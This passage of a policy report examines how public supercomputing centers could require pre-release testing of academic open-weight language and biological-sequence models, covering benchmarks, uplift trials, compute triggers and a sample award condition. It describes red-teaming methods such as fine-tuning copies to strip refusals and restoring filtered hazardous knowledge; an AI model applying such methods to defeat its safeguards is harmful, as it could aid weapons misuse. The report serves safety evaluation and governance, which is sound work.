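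### The steps of a test program

The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses | Who can run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmarks | Facts and reasoning relevant to weapons or cyberattacks | Practical skill and long tasks | The developers | A little machine time |
| Expert probing | Accuracy and detail of answers in realistic conversations | Whether a novice could use the answers | Specialists in each type of weapon | Weeks of expert time |
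| Tests of altered versions | Abilities once refusals are gone or after further training | Attackers with better data or methods | Developers with training experience | Machine time and engineers |
| Cyber exercises | Ability to break into practice systems | Well-defended real networks | Security companies and government teams | Isolated computers and engineers |
| Human uplift trials | How much better people do with the model | Rare successes and skilled users | Research groups with a laboratory or a panel of experts | Thousands of hours of people's time |

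Knowledge scores can easily mislead. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that the Apertus team used, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions. The Apertus models scored in the fifties on the full WMDP, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, so part of their lead over guessing may come from how the questions are written. A center that required WMDP would do better to specify the filtered version.

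Better benchmarks require work from experts before anyone runs a model. For one OpenAI test, scientists with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures they had used that are not available online. They then introduced an error into each one and asked what had gone wrong. The final version has 52 procedures, and 12 other experts answered questions on them to provide a human score for comparison. An academic team could reuse a test like this if its owner shared it, but would struggle to build one.

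### Testing what an attacker could build

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tested it by training copies to be as dangerous as they could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as technically skilled, with a computing budget of at least a million dollars but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

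The OpenAI team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, the team then trained the model on specialist questions while letting it search the web. The altered copy did much better on several biology tests, but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also scored lower on most tests than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat.

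Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search, so testing only the unmodified model without search would understate what an attacker could do with it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about software that lets a model plan, use other tools and act on the results. The Apertus team tested versions with refusals removed, and a fuller test would add search and some specialist training.

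Even OpenAI's test only estimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were small and their tools simple, and that adding the hazardous texts they had filtered out of the training data might have improved the model further. The work also required engineers experienced in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The Apertus team used this technique on version 1.5, so it could probably attempt a smaller test, but many academic groups could not.

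A developer can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. A list of suspicious terms flagged about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents in the data for the final part of training and kept the harmless ones.

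The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also stayed poor at hazardous biology after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could use a hazardous passage in the prompt, and no defense the researchers tried withstood further training combined with such a passage. A tester would need to try both further training and hazardous prompts before concluding that filtering had worked.

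OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering does little. The company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a center that first examines a model just before release cannot use filtering to fix any problems it finds.

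### Cyber exercises

Cyber exercises test whether a model equipped with tools can break into a program or network. The simplest are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must find hidden text by exploiting a flaw in a program. Cyber ranges are harder because the model must get through a small simulated network. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 puzzles, but this barely improved its results on harder ones. No version of the model completed any of the five cyber ranges without hints.

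The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. As with Apertus 1.5, a reassuring result could become outdated once a later version handles long tasks better. Commercial models have improved a great deal since these tests in 2025, and academic models could follow.

A center would need to specify how many tries a test should allow. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level ones. Someone searching for flaws in their own copy of a program can make hundreds of tries, but that many on a live network would probably set off alarms. The center would also need an isolated place to run the test, since access terms such as Discoverer's forbid many of the activities involved.

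### Trials with people

All these tests measure the model alone. A human uplift trial compares people with and without access to the model, which is much closer to the question that matters.

The largest such trial in a laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI.

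The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), and its members generally got further through the procedures before failing.

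Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

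This is good evidence that high benchmark scores do not translate directly into laboratory success, but weak evidence that the models were safe, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent, so expert judgment about uplift can also be far off.

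A conclusive trial would have to be much larger. Suppose that 6.6 percent of people succeed with the internet alone and that a model doubles this to 13.2 percent. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constants are set for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The formula gives about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as in this trial. A center could not reasonably expect a university team to run a trial that large for every model the team releases.

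Smaller studies can still be useful. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had the internet and an OpenAI model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, draw no firm conclusion from such small numbers. They argue that such studies should focus on where people get stuck and how the model helps them, because people vary too much for statistical tests to work well.

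Studies can be larger when participants write plans instead of carrying them out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model. The 527 participants, none of them experts, planned a chemical, biological or radiological attack or the theft and smuggling of nuclear material. Some used only ordinary internet search, and others had the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on one day and revised its work with the model on another.

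A panel of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

The study also shows the limits of expert probing on its own. Experts rated the instruction as at least expert-level in 69 percent of the model-assisted chemical plans, yet the model gave no material uplift in that field over internet search. Even in biology, the share rated that highly was 19 percent. An evaluator who looked only for expert-level answers would have raised an alarm in all four fields, but in only one after comparing the model with a search engine.

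Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only guess at their chances of success. The three human studies also leave out most people with real expertise, for whom a model might be more useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who wants to work with pathogens might gain more than a beginner or a virologist, but none of the three studies tested this.

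Amazon responded to the radiological result with extra safety training and a better content filter, and the model then passed a repeat of the test. An open-weight developer could copy only the safety training, which users can undo. After a bad result, it would therefore have fewer options short of delaying the release or retraining the model.

### Whether a weaker model adds any risk

The Apertus team accepted some weak results partly because common open-weight models did worse. By the same reasoning, an academic model weaker than those people can already download may add almost nothing to an attacker's abilities.

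Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered whether an attacker could train the larger model to the High level, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company answered no to both, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered copy scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web search.

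This argument is convincing for most academic language models. The 70B version of Apertus 1.5 has about the same hazardous knowledge as Llama 3.3, and outside testers found it less useful for cyberattacks than other common open models. An attacker would therefore have little reason to choose it.

The argument has weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues share the worry that many small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level, which is why OpenAI also asked whether its model was dangerous in absolute terms. A general comparison can also hide a strength in one subject. Gupta and colleagues found that one model's results differed greatly across four types of weapon, and an academic model trained on specialist scientific literature could outperform a stronger general model in that specialty.

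The comparison also has to be fair. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be more dangerous but compared it with unaltered rival models. This made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was, which is a safer mistake than understating the danger. A university that compared its ordinary chat model with a rival model whose refusals had been removed would make its own model look relatively safer than it was. A center could prevent this by requiring the same alterations to both models.

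A sensible rule would exempt a model from the expensive tests if it scored clearly below a named public model on the cheap ones, after testers had modified both models so that they don't refuse requests. The center would have to update the named model regularly.

### Biological models

The baseline argument is weakest for models trained on biological sequences. These models learn from DNA or proteins much as a language model learns from text. Given the genetic material that normally surrounds a certain kind of gene, the DNA model Evo can write a new gene to fit. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes using Evo to design new genes that work. Such designs could be valuable in medicine, but similar methods might one day help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous. There are also far fewer strong biological models than language models, so a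 single release could add more to what is publicly available.

Some academic models need very little computing to train. The first Evo has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion nucleotides, the units of DNA. By the rule used earlier for language models, that took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the estimate for Apertus 70B. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that training took two weeks on 64 GPUs and two more on 128. That is about 64,500 GPU-hours, which an ordinary academic allocation would easily cover.

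Evo 2 is much larger, with up to 40 billion parameters and over 9.3 trillion nucleotides of training data, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Those figures imply about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the estimate for Apertus 70B. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP by the company's count.

A testing condition at public centers would probably have missed both of these larger models. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit that led the work on Evo 2, trained it on Nvidia's commercial cloud, and a private company developed ESM3. But researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States trained GenSLMs, a similar family of genome models, partly on the laboratory's public supercomputer, Polaris, and adapted them to the coronavirus to help identify worrying variants.

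These models produce sequences instead of answers, so testing them requires different methods. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model predicts the genomes of human viruses, the effects of mutations and how deadly different flu strains are to mice. It applies these tests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, whose developers deliberately left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data.

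Further training partly reversed the filtering. The model caught up in less than one GPU-hour at predicting the genomes of viruses closely related to those in the new training data, but it improved much less on more distantly related viruses. About 29 GPU-hours of training raised the match between its predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still weak on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Filtering was much less reliable here than in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, so a center should not accept it as a substitute for testing a biological model.

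### Choosing what triggers a test

A center could decide which models need testing by their training compute or by what they can do. A rule based on compute is much easier to administer, because the research team can estimate compute before training and the center can roughly check the estimate against its own records.

However, no single compute threshold works well. A testing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU uses, would cover none of the academic models described so far. A threshold of 10^24 would cover Evo 2 but not the 8B version of Apertus 1.5. A threshold of 10^23 would cover many low-risk models for translation and small languages, but not the first Evo. Further training of someone else's model could use less compute than any of these thresholds.

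A capability-based trigger avoids these problems because it depends directly on whether a model reaches a certain level, such as matching the best public model on a corrected version of WMDP. Its drawback is that someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. A team could also keep the score low by testing poorly. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting the criteria before collecting any data, which would make it harder for a team to explain away an unwelcome result. They also expect the exact thresholds to need revision as models improve.

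Benchmarks and expert evaluation work better together. A center could ask for the cheap benchmark tests on every language model above a low compute level, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, and on any biological sequence model regardless of size. Only models that scored close to the best public ones, or unexpectedly well in one subject, would need expert evaluation. Benchmarks are too crude for a final decision, but they are good enough to identify which models need a closer look.

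### Machine time or expert time

One percent of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 is 90,000 GPU-hours. The table gives a rough budget for testing a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming each running copy uses four GPUs.

| Work | GPU-hours | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks on several versions | 2,000 | A generous allowance |
| Expert probing | 5,760 | Two copies for 30 days |
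| Four attempts to restore hazardous knowledge | 1,400 | Ten times the cost for a model with a tenth of the parameters |
| Cyber exercises | 11,520 | Four copies for 30 days |
| A human trial | 10,750 | Two copies for eight weeks |
| Total | 31,430 | |

The third row uses the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues, each of which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The whole program would take about a third of the budget, or 0.35 percent of the allocation.

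An OpenAI-style worst-case test is the main exception. At two to three dollars per GPU-hour, a million dollars would buy roughly 330,000 to 500,000 GPU-hours, about 4 to 6 percent of the Apertus allocation. A team with the remaining 58,000 or so GPU-hours could imitate an attacker with a smaller budget, but it could not claim to have tested OpenAI's worst case.

Data filtering could also take a lot of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, to filter the data for a model trained on 550 billion tokens. If computing time grew in proportion to the amount of text, filtering the 15 trillion tokens behind Apertus would take about 79,000 GPU-hours. Much of the work is keyword matching, which ordinary processors can do, so a well-organized team could probably use far fewer GPU-hours.

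People's time is harder to find. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. The Amazon study took only about 3,900 hours of participants' time, but it produced some 700 plans, each scored by at least four experts. At an hour per score, the scoring would take about 2,800 hours of specialist work. Recruitment was also slow, as the organizers invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 suitable participants.

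Having experts probe a model costs much less than running a human trial. Three specialists working for a month would provide around 500 hours, enough to question a model in several fields and compare its answers with web search results. This is probably the most a center could justify for most academic models. Human trials make more sense as occasional shared studies of the best open models, since the results would help many teams interpret their own benchmarks.

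A fixed percentage would also work badly for small projects. One percent of the EuroLLM team's grant of 2 million GPU-hours would be 20,000, about enough for every test in the table except the human trial. One percent of the time used for the first Evo would be only 645 GPU-hours. That would cover the tests by Wei and colleagues, but the virologist needed to interpret them would cost as much as for a much larger model.

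### Who could supply the experts

Government AI institutes are an obvious choice to run the tests. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, worked on the filtering study with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models. They therefore know how to alter an open-weight model and measure the result. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has evaluated Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Both bodies focus on the most capable systems, so a university model might wait a long time to be tested.

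Defense laboratories such as Spiez, which received early access to Apertus 1.5, can compare a model's answers with information about weapons that universities do not have. But they may be unable to explain a bad result to the developers without revealing secrets. A center could accept a short written conclusion and keep the details confidential.

National laboratories that run supercomputers may be the best places to test these models. Los Alamos has large computers, biologists and a national security AI office, and its pilot study showed that it can organize an uplift trial with its own employees. The French atomic energy commission, CEA, works on nuclear weapons and runs the TGCC computing center. Specialists at such a laboratory could test a model on the machine that trained it, so the unreleased weights would never have to leave the site. The laboratory would need to keep the testers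 separate from anyone who stood to gain from the model's release.

Most European centers have no such specialists on site and would need to share them. SecureBio already runs automated biology tests for developers, and security companies can run cyber exercises, as Orange Cyberdefense did for Apertus. Demand would be modest at first, because public machines have produced only a handful of large language models since 2022, and many of those would need only the cheap tests. A small team serving all the EuroHPC centers could probably handle the rest if it could call on outside specialists for weapons questions.

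## How a testing condition could work and the arguments over it

The idea that a supplier of computing time could help regulate AI comes mostly from work on commercial cloud companies. A public center has one advantage over these companies, because it reviews each project and knows its users. But it also has a disadvantage, because academic teams publish their weights and may need nothing more from the center once training is over. A testing condition therefore has to take effect while a team still wants computing time, for this model or the next one.

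### Why computing power is easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They give four reasons. Computing power is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because chips and operations can be counted. Its supply is concentrated because one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML can build.

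A finished model is much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, which is a good reason to attach a rule to training rather than wait for release.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a company that rents out computing power. It can protect a customer's model from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by cutting off access. A provider can also write safety rules into its terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. A testing condition would essentially be a rule of this kind.

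Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a provider to keep records and suspend accounts, and feasible for it to estimate how much computing a large job has used. But a provider cannot currently confirm that a customer ran a particular evaluation unless it sees the customer's code or data, which is a serious gap for a testing condition.

Later work has questioned how widely the theory applies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that the most advanced AI needs enormous computing power, but finds that the limits of this kind of control are clearest within the US, because the country has mostly used it to deny technology to foreign rivals. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the approach gets harder as developers make more of their progress after the main training run. A provider would then have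 to learn what its customers were using the chips for, which is more intrusive than noticing one very large job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that existing policies often assume, without demonstrating it, that the necessary technical controls will work.

These criticisms matter less for a public center, whose job is to allocate computing time and which can ask applicants what they will use it for. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same four roles to shared public computing and argues that a provider able to enforce export controls could, under different governance, provide the monitoring and graduated sanctions that a shared resource needs.

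### What changes at a public center

A public center already has the names of the researchers, their institutions and a written plan before it grants any computing time. Much of the work on cloud companies tries to solve the problem of identifying customers, which public centers don't have. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government require providers to check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing, much as banks check theirs. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) includes a similar requirement among its proposals for the industry.

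A public supercomputing center can also ask for more information. *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article, describes how cloud companies use encryption and contracts to limit their own access to customers' data. An academic team that intends to publish its code and evaluation results has much less to hide. It could give the center its test logs or let the center's staff rerun a sample of the tests. Either would largely close the gap that Heim and colleagues identified.

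Cloud companies and public centers also have different incentives. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer planning a large deployment could have to submit audit results before a cloud company gives it access. They would leave the decision to regulators, because the company earns money by granting access. A public center doesn't profit from each user, although it has other reasons to want famous models trained on its machine.

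That proposal also depends on the developer needing the provider's chips to run the model for customers. A team that publishes its weights doesn't need them for that, so the center has to set its condition before training, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

The theory fits academic models least well on size. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing from controls, and they give 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold that no university laboratory would reach. But they also say that subsidized computing for nonprofit groups must have oversight, because poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. This argument rests on the public subsidy, so it applies to models of any size.

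The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) proposed that the US government make pre-deployment evaluation and other safety practices a condition of its contracts with AI and cloud companies. A funder could attach the same condition to awards of computing time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines public compute to include vouchers for private cloud services as well as government supercomputers. A condition attached to the award would apply to both.

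### From application to the next application

A center has the most power over a project when the team applies. It can review the proposed model, the data, the people and, if it asks, the plans for release, and it can refuse the whole allocation. The model doesn't exist yet, so the center can't see test results, but it can reasonably ask for a test plan and a promise to carry it out.

The award agreement turns that promise into a contract. Signing it is also the center's last easy chance to add terms, because a team that has already hired staff and prepared its data will object to new ones. The center could release the computing time in stages and hold back the last tenth until the team has arranged its tests. A tenth of the allocation for Apertus 1.5 would have been 900,000 GPU-hours, enough to matter to the team.

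During training, the center sees how many processors the team uses and for how long. It can also measure power use and traffic between processors. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used such data to tell AI jobs apart with 95 percent accuracy, though they warn that real systems are messier and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. A public center would mainly use the data to check a team's declaration. If a team said it was training ten small models but ran one job across thousands of processors for weeks, the center could ask it to explain the difference.

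The center can suspend the project at any time, but this threat weakens as training goes on because teams regularly save copies of the partly trained model, and a copy from near the end is almost as useful as the finished version. Some hosts can step in at regular points. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that lends a computing cluster to safety researchers, limits each job to 48 hours unless its staff approve a longer one, and accepts only research it has approved in advance.

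Copying the weights takes little time. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about two minutes. The center may notice the traffic, but it looks like the transfer of any other large scientific file. The center could require approval before weights leave the machine, as some secure facilities for health records do with research results. That would be a big change for an open research center, and a determined team could disguise the file.

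Once the weights have left the center, it can only refuse to host the model, to announce it, or to provide computing time for the next version. After publication, the center can see only what is on the public download page. Its main remaining leverage is the next application for computing time, which may be years away or may never come.

### A sample condition

The table shows a sample condition applied to a run the size of the first Apertus 70B. The numbers are illustrative, and a center would need to adjust them with its users.

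| Part | Sample wording | A run like Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | You plan to publish a language model trained here with more than 10^23 FLOP, a model that someone else built and you trained further here with more than 10^22, or any model of biological sequences. | About 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 67 times the trigger |
| Tests | You run the center's benchmarks on your model and on a copy with refusals removed. If the model scores no more than five points below a named public model on hazardous knowledge, an outside tester must also examine it. | 54.9 percent on WMDP, against 57.1 for Llama 3.3 70B, so an outside test is needed |
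| Tester | The center pays an approved tester that has no stake in the release. If none is free within 30 days, you do the tests yourselves and say so in your report. | A government laboratory for weapons and a security company for cyberattacks |
| Deadline | You send the center a report at least 30 days before release, even if your account has closed. | Early August for a release in early September |
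| Who decides | Three people from outside the center and the project answer within 15 days. They may delay the weights only if the model would materially help someone cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack, beyond what public models already allow. If they do not answer, you may release. | No panel member from CSCS, ETH Zurich or EPFL |
| Appeal | You may see the reasons and appeal to three different people, who answer within 30 days. Any delay ends after six months unless the panel renews it. | A decision at most 15 days after the planned release, if the team appeals at once |
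| Sanction | A late report brings a warning. Release without testing costs the project's leaders a year of new allocations, and release against a decision costs them three. | Loss of access to Alps for the people who made the decision |

The trigger is low because academic models are small by commercial standards. *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates all the computing in the US pilot at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half of what it took to train the first Apertus 70B, and the pilot divides it among many projects, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would never apply there.

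The sample condition covers biological models of any size because thresholds based on computing power can miss them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The first version of Evo would have fallen below even the lower threshold. Sastry and colleagues identify specialized models like these as a weakness of controls based on computing power.

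A center can use its own records to check roughly whether a project could reach the trigger. On chips like those in Alps, running at 30 percent of peak speed, reaching the trigger of 10^23 FLOP for a new language model takes about 94,000 GPU-hours. Projects with smaller allocations could not reach it at that speed, so the center would not need to check most of its users. A team with a larger allocation would state its model's size and number of training tokens, and the center could compare the resulting FLOP estimate with the GPU-hours used. For the first Apertus 70B, the estimate from parameters and tokens is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the run's 6 million GPU-hours would deliver 6.4 × 10^24 at the same speed. A large mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, although wasted time or many experiments could explain it.

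The Apertus team's simpler tests of version 1.0 would not have met this condition. Version 1.5 would have come much closer, though the team would still have had to give the center a full report before release.

A cutoff like the five-point margin can also be arbitrary. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.0 scored 5.7 points below Llama 3.3 on WMDP, so it would have avoided the outside test by 0.7 points. A center could let the tester look at any model near the cutoff, but some cases will be hard to decide wherever the cutoff is set.

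### Academic freedom and open science

Researchers have good reason to distrust a rule that lets a public body delay publication. A government might use safety as a pretext for delaying a model whose outputs criticize officials or embarrass a ministry. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing could be used to suppress dissent or protect existing power.

The sample condition limits this danger by listing the only grounds for delay. It covers only the weights, so the team can publish its paper, its code and most of its data at any time. It also gives the decision to people outside the center and requires them to explain it. These limits would have to be part of the award agreement, because a promise to use a broad power sparingly would not be reassuring.

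Nobody has a right to an allocation, and research facilities already attach conditions to their use. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), which describes an AI model of a fusion device, reports that the model's developers can share it on request but cannot release its training data unless recipients sign a user agreement with DIII-D, an American fusion facility. However, a team with no other suitable machine can hardly refuse a center's terms, which limits the argument that it consented to them.

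In the United States, a public center would also face constitutional questions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines proposals to license models and classify AI research, concludes that free-speech law may give models some protection but does not rule out regulation. It also finds that the government must define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in a model, because due process applies from that point. This gives a center a practical reason to include an appeal and to state in the agreement who owns the weights while the panel decides.

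Any delay also postpones the outside scrutiny that BigScience hoped to gain from an early release. A 30-day delay would reduce that benefit only slightly, but a long one would reduce it much more, so a center that imposed a long delay should offer outside researchers supervised access to the model in the meantime.

### Who is competent to judge

Staff at a supercomputing center know how to keep thousands of processors working together, but few can tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is useful to an attacker. If the center had to judge the test results itself, it might approve everything or refuse anything that looked alarming.

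Under the sample condition, the center checks only that the report has arrived and that the right tests were done, while experts judge the model. Keeping these roles separate matters for credibility as well as skill. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists criticizes US executive order EO 14409 for letting the same body set the standards for testing advanced models and check whether models meet them. Without an outside check, nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

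Some public laboratories already have the computers and experts needed to test AI models. According to the US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, teams at its national laboratories use their own computers to red-team AI models (attack them to find weaknesses). In May 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examine unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

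The objection is about a shortage of outside testers. Government testers concentrate on the leading commercial models, and small countries may have no tester at all. The 30-day fallback in the sample condition keeps this shortage from blocking a release indefinitely, but it also means that models no outsider has time to examine will be tested only by their developers.

### Liability

A center might worry that asking for tests would make it responsible for the model. If it accepts a test report and someone later uses the model to cause harm, the victims could argue that the center approved the release. If the report contained a warning that nobody acted on, the center's position would be worse.

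The agreement can say that the developer remains responsible and that accepting a report does not certify the model as safe. These terms should help the center in a dispute with the developer. They may not protect it from claims by victims, who never signed the agreement, though this would vary by country. A center would want legal advice and probably insurance, or a promise from its government to cover claims.

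Avoiding tests may not protect a center from liability, however. A center that supplies the machine, helps tune the software and announces the model is already closely connected to it. If something went wrong, the center would have to explain why it had never asked about the risks. The liability objection is a better argument for giving the decision to an outside panel than for having no condition.

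### Delay

Academic projects often depend on short contracts and fixed grant deadlines, and a model can lose much of its scientific interest if a better one appears first. A slow review could therefore harm these projects even if the panel eventually approved every model. Sastry and colleagues make the related point that giving many parties a veto can block even the kinds of progress the veto was meant to protect.

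Most of the testing can happen while other work continues. A training run of 6 million GPU-hours takes at least two months on 4,096 processors, the most that the first Apertus run used. Testers could prepare during that time and start on the base model while the developers were still training it to chat. In version 1.5, that later training hardly changed the models' scores on hazardous knowledge, so early results would usually remain useful. The team would then repeat some of the tests on the release candidate.

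A 30-day wait is also close to what the Apertus team did when it let outside experts check version 1.5 a month before release. An open-ended review is the bigger risk, so the sample condition lets the team release the model if the panel does not answer in time. This gives the panel a reason to answer on time, but a disorganized panel could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

### False assurance from a weak test

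A poor test can be worse than none if people believe it. A team could run an easy test and then advertise that a national supercomputing center had checked the model. Users and other governments might then be less careful with it.

Forms that developers fill in about themselves are especially easy to pass. The checklist in the IGNITE paper includes a question about safeguards for models and data that people might misuse. The developers answered that it did not apply because they would not release the dataset. They plan to share the model on request, but did not discuss its risks. A model of fusion plasma is unlikely to help anyone cause harm, so their answer may well be right. But if a center accepted the same answer from a team with a biological model, it would learn nothing about whether that model could be misused.

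A center can reduce this problem by naming the tests, requiring altered copies and rerunning a sample of the results. It should also control how people describe the outcome. A public statement could list the tests, who ran them and which risks the tests did not cover, and the agreement could forbid the team from calling the model "approved" or "safe". Some false reassurance would remain, because many readers will see that a test took place and look no further. But most academic models now get no outside test, which leaves people with even less information.

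### Blocking a release or only disclosing the results

The sample condition lets a panel delay a release. A milder version would require the team only to run the tests and disclose the results, and the team would still decide whether to release the model. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has recommended something close to this for some open-weight models. It recommended testing them before their weights become widely available and making the results public as far as possible.

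A duty to disclose avoids several objections. Researchers still make the decisions, no appeals process is needed, and the developer clearly remains responsible. Teams also have less reason to test badly, because a worrying result would not automatically stop their project. Under such a rule, the center would have received the safety scores for Apertus 1.5 before release and could have asked whether Spiez Laboratory had finished its work.

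Full disclosure can be dangerous. If a team finds that its model is unusually good at designing toxins and publishes the finding and the weights, it has told attackers which model to download. But if the complete report went only to the center, the center might know about a serious danger and have no right to act on it.

Sastry and colleagues argue that rules should act in advance, as blocking a release does, only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterward. Mass-casualty weapons meet that standard, while bias, bad health advice and most ordinary misuse do not. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, places a formal check before publication last of four regulatory steps, after risk assessments, better security and audits of data centers. A public center could likewise start with disclosure and add a power to block once it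 had a competent tester and some experience of the results.

In practice, the two versions are more alike than they seem, because the penalty under both is the loss of future computing time. A power to block release would work mainly on teams that intend to obey it, which includes most university groups. A researcher alarmed by a test result might even welcome a panel with the authority to stop the release. In the rare case that a team would publish anyway, the center would need to call in the national authorities, and it could do that only if it had seen the results in time.

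## Whether the centers would be willing

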